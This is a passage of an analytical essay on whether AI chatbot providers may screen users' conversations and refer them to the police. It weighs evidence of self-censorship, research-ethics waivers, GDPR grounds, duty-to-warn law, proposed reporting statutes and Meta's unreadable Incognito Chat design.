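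Festic and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in the autumn of 2023. Over six weeks they sent 19 prompts to 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, deciding at random each time whether a participant would see an account of how companies or governments collect data about people. When participants had seen more of these accounts than usual, they felt less comfortable looking for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details online. However, people who saw more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer. The experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of months before and after a scandal, but it measured how comfortable people said they felt. Some of them may have searched for the same things anyway.

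### What chatbot users hold back

Recent studies show that people change what they write to chatbots when they think about who might read it. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) examines people who share an account. Some avoided intimate subjects or wrote more formally because the others might look. Some deleted chats afterwards or opened a separate free account for personal questions. They worried about friends and siblings, not the provider. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) added a privacy panel to a chatbot, and seven participants became more cautious after using it. One realised how much they had been telling chatbots "without knowing it".

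*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which users deleted sensitive details that the chatbot didn't need and made others vaguer when it needed some context. Someone who asks how to write to an estranged brother, for example, can leave out his name and still get equally useful advice. But the same research found that some users avoided certain tasks altogether, so they got no help from the chatbot with those tasks.

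Other evidence suggests that many people hold back very little. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users, who said that a chatbot's detailed understanding and useful answers led them to disclose more. The researchers had selected people who found chatbots empathetic, so the interviews can't show how common this is. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, nearly two thirds of respondents had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations, but most used it at least once a week. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, a quarter said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, while people who used them for health were split on whether they felt comfortable sharing personal health information.

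None of these studies compares what people ask when they know a provider screens for misuse with what they ask when they don't. The nearest comparison, between WildChat and the donated ChatGPT histories, involves different services with different users. The Wikipedia results can't be assumed to apply to chatbots either, because Snowden revealed secret government surveillance, while providers mention their screening in policies that few people read. Self-censorship might therefore be weaker among chatbot users now and grow as arrests make the news. A researcher could test for self-censorship by recruiting volunteers, showing a random half a clear notice about staff review and police reports, and later comparing the subjects the two groups raised.

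### Weighing the costs against the harm prevented

Published measurements exist only for the harms of monitoring, not its benefits, and they are incomplete. OpenAI's figures put an upper limit on the accuracy of one image tool, and the Snowden studies estimate how much lawful reading and searching people gave up. The evidence on violence prevented by monitoring chatbots consists of individual cases and totals of referrals. Nobody knows whether the woman arrested in Florida would have attacked anyone, and OpenAI's count of referrals measures only its own activity. ROOST similarly notes that reports of child abuse material reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is.

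To estimate how much harm referrals prevent, a researcher would need to know what similar people did when nobody reported them. Randomly withholding credible threats from the police for a study would be indefensible. But OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals, and a researcher with access to police records could compare cases that narrowly failed the old criteria with similar cases that met the new ones.

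Until someone does this, the comparison depends on guesses. In the invented example, 8 planners and 100 harmless people were left after review. If a quarter of the planners would have attacked and the police stopped half of those attacks, monitoring would prevent one attack. Many people would accept a hundred short, polite police visits in return, but far fewer would accept a hundred arrests. If monitoring also led one user in a hundred to withhold a single question, 10 million users would leave 100,000 questions unasked. Most would probably be trivial, but a few might be from people who were afraid of a violent partner and wanted to know how to leave safely.

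## Justifying monitoring without consent

Ethics boards sometimes waive the consent requirement and let researchers study people without asking them, even when the data are private. A provider that can't honestly say its users consented might appeal to this kind of waiver, which is the strongest justification left to it in research ethics.

### The waiver test

The Common Rule lists the conditions for waiving consent in 45 CFR 46.116(f). The research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort people can expect is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. It must be impracticable to do the research without the waiver. If the research uses data that identify people, it must also be impracticable to use unidentifiable data instead. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the researcher must give participants more information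 afterwards where appropriate.

The rule mainly covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct, so it generally doesn't legally bind a company's own safety work. The ethical test here is whether a careful board would have approved the monitoring if the provider had asked.

| Condition | Aggregate usage analysis | Screening of accounts | Referral to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Met, if nobody can get from a total back to a person | Doubtful. Most users notice nothing, but some lose an account or have a stranger read their chats | Not met. Arrest and a criminal charge are not everyday risks |
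| Impracticable without a waiver | Doubtful. Volunteers can supply chats, though they may differ from other users | Met. People planning misuse would refuse | Met. Asking would warn the suspect |
| Identifiable data needed | Met only if the provider removes identities, since totals don't need them | Met. The provider has to link conversations and act on an account | Met. The police need to know whom to look for |
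| No harm to rights and welfare | Met | Doubtful unless users can appeal effectively | Not met. The user may lose their liberty over words they thought were private |
| Information afterwards | Met if the provider publishes the results | Feasible, but users may never hear of a review that cleared them | Feasible once the investigation allows it, but no company promises it |

None of the three clearly qualifies for a waiver of consent. Aggregate analysis is the least harmful, but it has the weakest claim that asking for consent is impracticable, because data donation works. The federal committee that advises on these rules has stressed that the research itself must be impracticable without a waiver, not just that consent is difficult to get. A board might still accept that data from volunteers would be unrepresentative. A provider could make its case much easier by telling users about the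 analysis and letting them opt out.

For screening, the result depends on how one counts risk. In the invented example of 10 million users, about 10,000 harmless people had a stranger read their chats, and about 100 of them remained on the list after this human review. A defender could count only those 100, or one in 100,000 users, and say that people run larger risks every time they cross a road. But the risk is much higher for crime novelists and people in a crisis than for someone who asks for recipes. A board would probably approve the automated check and want a separate justification for what happens after a flag.

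The same part of the rule bars a board from waiving consent for storing and reusing a person's identifiable data if that person was asked for broad consent and refused. By analogy, a provider that asks users whether it may train on their chats shouldn't train its safety models on the flagged chats of those who declined, though Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed this.

Referring users to the police puts them at too much risk to qualify for a waiver of consent, and better procedures can't change that. Researchers who report child abuse rely on a duty to the child rather than a waiver, so a justification for police referral also has to start with the people it protects.

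### Public health surveillance

In most countries doctors must report certain infections, such as tuberculosis, to the health authorities, often with the patient's name, and the patient can't refuse. The World Health Organization's 2017 guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance defend this practice on the grounds that everyone benefits from knowing where a disease is spreading and that gaps in the data can hide an outbreak. Under the guidelines, people have an obligation to contribute when the authorities need complete data and have proper protections in place, and informed consent is not required.

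Letting people opt out would leave gaps in misuse screening too, because those who opted out would include the people the provider most needs to find. But the WHO attaches duties to the exemption from consent. Whoever runs the surveillance must have a legitimate public health purpose, and must identify, minimise and disclose the risks before starting. They must also secure the data, consider the concerns of the communities involved and report the results to the people who need them. A provider that followed these rules would have to publish its error rates, which companies have mostly not done for detecting threats in text.

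The last of the 17 guidelines says that agencies should not share identifiable surveillance data with bodies likely to use them against individuals, or for purposes unrelated to public health. People avoid clinics if they expect a visit from the police as a result, which makes the data worse. The public health model can therefore excuse counting, and perhaps screening, without consent, but its own rules weigh against reporting a named user to the police.

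Critics could also object that a health ministry is accountable to a legislature and the courts, while a provider decides for itself what to look for and how closely to look. A regulator could reduce this difference by setting the purposes of monitoring and inspecting the results. Until one does, providers that rely on the comparison are claiming an exemption that the WHO wrote for accountable public bodies.

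### Legitimate interests in European law

Under the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Another is the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or of somebody else. An organisation that relies on this ground must have a lawful and specific purpose, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The regulation calls for particular care when the person is a child.

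Suppose a provider wants to stop people using its chatbot for fraud. This aim easily passes the purpose test, because the GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Whether the monitoring passes the other two tests depends on the step involved.

| Step | Is it necessary? | How does the balance come out? |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks each message as it arrives | Yes, to refuse fraudulent requests in time | In favour, if a flag leads only to a refusal |
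| The provider keeps chats for 30 days to compare them | Only for fraud that shows across several conversations, and only if a shorter period would miss it | Close, since it keeps everyone's chats to catch a few people |
| An employee reads a flagged chat | Yes, where software can't judge intent | In favour, if few people have access and the suspected harm is serious |
| The provider keeps flagged text for two years | Hard to show once a reviewer has dismissed the flag | Against, for dismissed flags |

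Providers haven't published the evidence that the second row needs. A company would have to compare, say, seven days of storage with thirty and report how many fraud rings it would have missed with the shorter period. Keeping chat histories for users' convenience doesn't by itself justify storing them for monitoring, because European law requires a legal ground for each purpose.

Users also have a right to object to monitoring. If a user objects, the provider must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override that user's interests. It could probably do so for a suspected scammer, but it would have to explain its reasons, which the research waiver doesn't require.

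Processing sensitive data is harder to justify. The message about the brother's drinking arguably contains health data, which the provider can't process on the basis of legitimate interests alone. It also needs one of the regulation's special exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. Nobody can remove every mention of illness, religion or sex from millions of chats before scanning them, so screening in Europe may not be clearly lawful without a statute authorizing it.

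The GDPR's preamble treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case as a legitimate interest. But in its 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU's Court of Justice said that a private company can't in principle rely on legitimate interest to process data for sharing with law enforcement, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. The two positions are compatible if a provider may report a crime it finds while protecting its service but may not search chats on behalf of the police.

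The main weakness of this ground is that the company does the weighing itself, and a regulator may not review it until years later. Constantin notes that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, €9 million of it for lacking an adequate legal basis. OpenAI contested the fine, which concerned training rather than screening.

### Protecting the service

A provider can also argue from its own rights. It owns the computers and may stop people from using them to send spam or break into other customers' accounts. US communications law accepts a version of this argument. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, De Mello Barreto (2025) notes that the federal limits on reading users' messages have exceptions for the ordinary course of business and for protecting the provider's rights and property.

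*Bubis v. United States* (1967) suggests a limit on monitoring that a company justifies as self-protection. A phone company suspected a customer of using a device to avoid long-distance charges, so it recorded all his calls over an extended period. Prosecutors used the recordings in a gambling case, but a federal appeals court excluded them because the company had recorded far more than it needed to protect itself. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider looking for stolen logins can examine an account's activity without collecting what its owner says about a divorce.

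Lawyers disagree about whether the modern statute covers chatbots. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford Law School, argues that it does. For over twenty years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it, and have counted search queries as "contents". Judge Corley left the question open in December when she ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge logs.

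A company relying on this ground can stretch its own interests to cover almost anything. A user who writes about shooting someone does no damage to the service, but the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could cost OpenAI a great deal, so the company could describe any dangerous or embarrassing user as a threat to its property. Cheon and colleagues left this exception out of their criteria for referrals because it protects the provider rather than people. The exception works well for spam, stolen accounts and attacks on the system, but in cases of violence the interests that matter are those of the potential victims.

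### The duty to protect someone else

Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously endangers, even if doing so means breaching the patient's confidentiality.

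Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that now impose a duty to warn or protect on therapists, 17 that permit a warning but don't require it, and four that recognise no such duty. No equivalent duty applied to OpenAI. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), the company's silence before the Tumbler Ridge shooting did not break Canadian law and would not have broken American law either.

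In a May article for *Fortune*, Lior (2026) proposed a narrow duty for AI companies, which courts would develop case by case. The duty would arise only when software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Tumbler Ridge would qualify for examination because both the flag and the review happened there. So might *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son took his own life, and that Google never restricted the account. Because the danger in that case was to the user, Lior suggests that even adults might name an emergency contact.

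Lior recognises several difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and content reviewers may lack their expertise. Poddar named his victim, while a chatbot user may threaten nobody in particular. A provider also holds the conversations of millions of people, far more than any therapist sees.

Lior writes that a duty to warn may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists because the companies owe their users less confidentiality. This reasoning seems backwards. Weak confidentiality is part of what users object to, and failing to protect privacy in one respect is a poor reason to reduce it in another. The danger to the victim is what justifies a warning, and it would justify one just as strongly if chats were fully confidential.

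The analogy also leaves out how the company got its information. The law governs what a therapist should do about something a patient has said, but it doesn't require the therapist to search other people's diaries. *Tarasoff* can therefore justify a referral once a reviewer has credible evidence, but it can't by itself justify the screening that produced the evidence.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* considers how far such a duty could spread. It discusses an article that would impose the duty on sellers of AI therapy apps, and finds the argument legally plausible because judges created the original duty and could extend it. If therapy apps have to report on their users, it is hard to say why a general chatbot or a household device that picks up the same words should not.

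It is also uncertain whether duties to warn save lives. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted these duties, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they expect a report, or therapists may avoid treating patients who have such thoughts. One study of state laws can't settle the question, but it is a reason to doubt that more warnings necessarily mean fewer deaths.

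### Proposals for a reporting law, and their critics

De Mello Barreto looks at two existing American laws that a government could copy. The first requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Courts have upheld this arrangement because, in one federal appeals court's words, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If the government required the searches, they could count as government searches and be subject to the Fourth Amendment.

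The second model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of customers and transactions and report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government couldn't see the records without legal process. De Mello Barreto accepts that chats reveal far more than bank transfers, so a similar law for AI would need stronger safeguards. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The law would ban the bulk transfer of unflagged chats, require deletion after a set period and stop the police from using the data for other purposes. Independent boards would watch for any expansion of the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

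These are good safeguards, and several of them would improve voluntary monitoring too. But a rule that covered only catastrophic harm would exclude most of the cases that have caused public anger. Unless the law defined catastrophe very loosely, the police couldn't use a report about a single person with a gun.

Others think that a reporting duty is the wrong remedy. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a strict duty would turn companies into predictors of violent crime, a job they are badly equipped to do. It proposes instead that governments negotiate agreements with providers and bring in more expertise from mental health workers and the police. Negotiation is quicker than legislation and can use that expertise directly, but a company can withdraw from an agreement, and its users have no part in the negotiations.

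Civil-liberties groups worry more about what happens to the stored conversations. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, objects to "reverse" warrants, in which the police name no suspect and order a company to search everyone's data, for instance to find all the people who typed a certain phrase. If a provider keeps chats for safety, the police could use such a warrant to search them, even if the provider does nothing wrong.

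In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) describes four ways a stored conversation can get out: the provider may pass it to the police, a government may demand it, an opponent may obtain it in a lawsuit, or a thief may steal it. All four risks arise from the storage and memory that make a chatbot useful, and a preservation request can keep a conversation on file even after the user tries to delete it. Christakis concludes that existing legal rules should be refined rather than replaced, and backed by technical limits on the provider's access. This is more convincing than a new reporting duty alone, which would address only one of the four risks.

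### What lawmakers had done by December 2026

Canada has come closest to a law on referrals. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) called for immediate action to regulate chatbots. The government's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, covers them. According to the first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada, a new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a provider should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The clause doesn't mention imminence, so it is broader than OpenAI's published test.

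The bill seems to leave the final decision to the provider. It would require each large chatbot service to publish a safety plan describing its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications it made. The regulator would also receive the circumstances of each notification, which the public version must omit. These rules would provide some of the information missing from OpenAI's count of 200 referrals, though they don't require providers to report how many notifications proved baseless.

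Bill C-34 states that it does not require providers to search proactively for harmful content. But it does require a chatbot to break off immediately and offer human crisis support when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or kill someone. Software can do that only by checking every message. The two provisions are compatible if the check happens as the chatbot answers and nobody stores the result, but the bill doesn't require this. It also exempts private messaging from its social media duties, but has no matching exemption for chatbot conversations.

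The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of gross global revenue, give companies a strong incentive to be overcautious at their users' expense. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes testimony from a digital-rights group that wants companies to assess whether each safety measure's effects on privacy and expression are proportionate, and wants the regulator to give written reasons on the same point. That amendment would bring something like an ethics board's reasoning into the law. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on the bill and the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, says that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

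The bill is not yet law. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations. As of December 5, the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act may already require chatbot providers to report some suspected crimes. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, even if the crime is only likely to happen. The Act defines hosting as storing, at users' request, information that they provide, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot fits. If it does, a provider in Europe has less discretion over referrals than OpenAI's notice implies, and it could cite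 a legal obligation instead of legitimate interests. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it sets no test for reporting a user to the police.

In the United States, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year, of which 16 became law. These laws commonly address self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* explains that most chatbot laws that require a protocol for suicidal users also require companies to report the total number of referrals. A referral typically directs the user to a crisis service. Because it sends no report to the police, it is much easier to justify without consent. The same article warns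 that chatbots handle explicit statements well but often miss vague ones, so a legal duty to respond doesn't guarantee that the software will detect the risk.

### Chatbots that the provider cannot read

On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode of its AI assistant for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in which Meta can't read the conversation. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how it works. The user's device first requests cryptographic proof that Meta's server is running the published version of the code, and sends nothing if the proof fails. The device then encrypts the message and sends it through a relay operated by another company. That company knows who the user is but can't read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the user's identity. Only an isolated part of the server's hardware can decrypt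 the message. The model generates its answer there, and the system then wipes the conversation from memory.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing hides text from staff but still sends them alerts, whereas Meta's design sends out nothing about an individual chat. Safety software inside the isolated hardware can make the model refuse a request and temporarily block someone who keeps trying, but Meta is not notified. A person sees a conversation only if the user reports it.

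Outside auditors have tested the underlying system. One firm, Trail of Bits, found 28 problems, eight of them severe, and Meta fixed those eight before launch. Christakis and Swire caution that audits can't show that a system is unbreakable, and that users still have to trust the chip makers and the relay company.

Incognito Chat bears on the necessity test because it shows that a company can run a mass-market chatbot without being able to read the chats. A provider can still argue that users want things the sealed design doesn't yet offer, such as a history and a memory of earlier conversations. If the same company offered sealed and monitored modes with equal prominence, choosing the monitored one would be much closer to real consent than accepting terms of service is now.

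The drawback is that Meta can't refer anyone to the police. If the Florida woman had written her messages in Incognito Chat, the software might have refused to continue or suggested help, but the sheriff would not have been told. Christakis and Swire doubt that encryption hinders investigators as much as the police often say, since investigators can still get location records, device data and much else. Their argument is reasonable when the police already have a suspect, but it is weaker for proactive referral, where the conversation may be the only reason to suspect anybody.

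The law may also encourage companies to stop monitoring chats. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on what OpenAI knew, and it knew because it had screened the account. A company that can't read chats knows much less that a court could examine. Lior expects courts would reject deliberate blindness. Christakis and Swire think plaintiffs could still argue that a company should have known of the risk. But they think accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company decides what its software will refuse.

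As a compromise, the isolated software could technically release a conversation to a human reviewer only if it met strict, published criteria, such as mentioning a named target and a weapon. But Meta could then no longer promise that nobody can read the chats, and a government could press it to widen the criteria. Security researchers raised the same objection in 2021, when Apple planned to check photos on people's phones for child abuse material before they reached its cloud storage. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.
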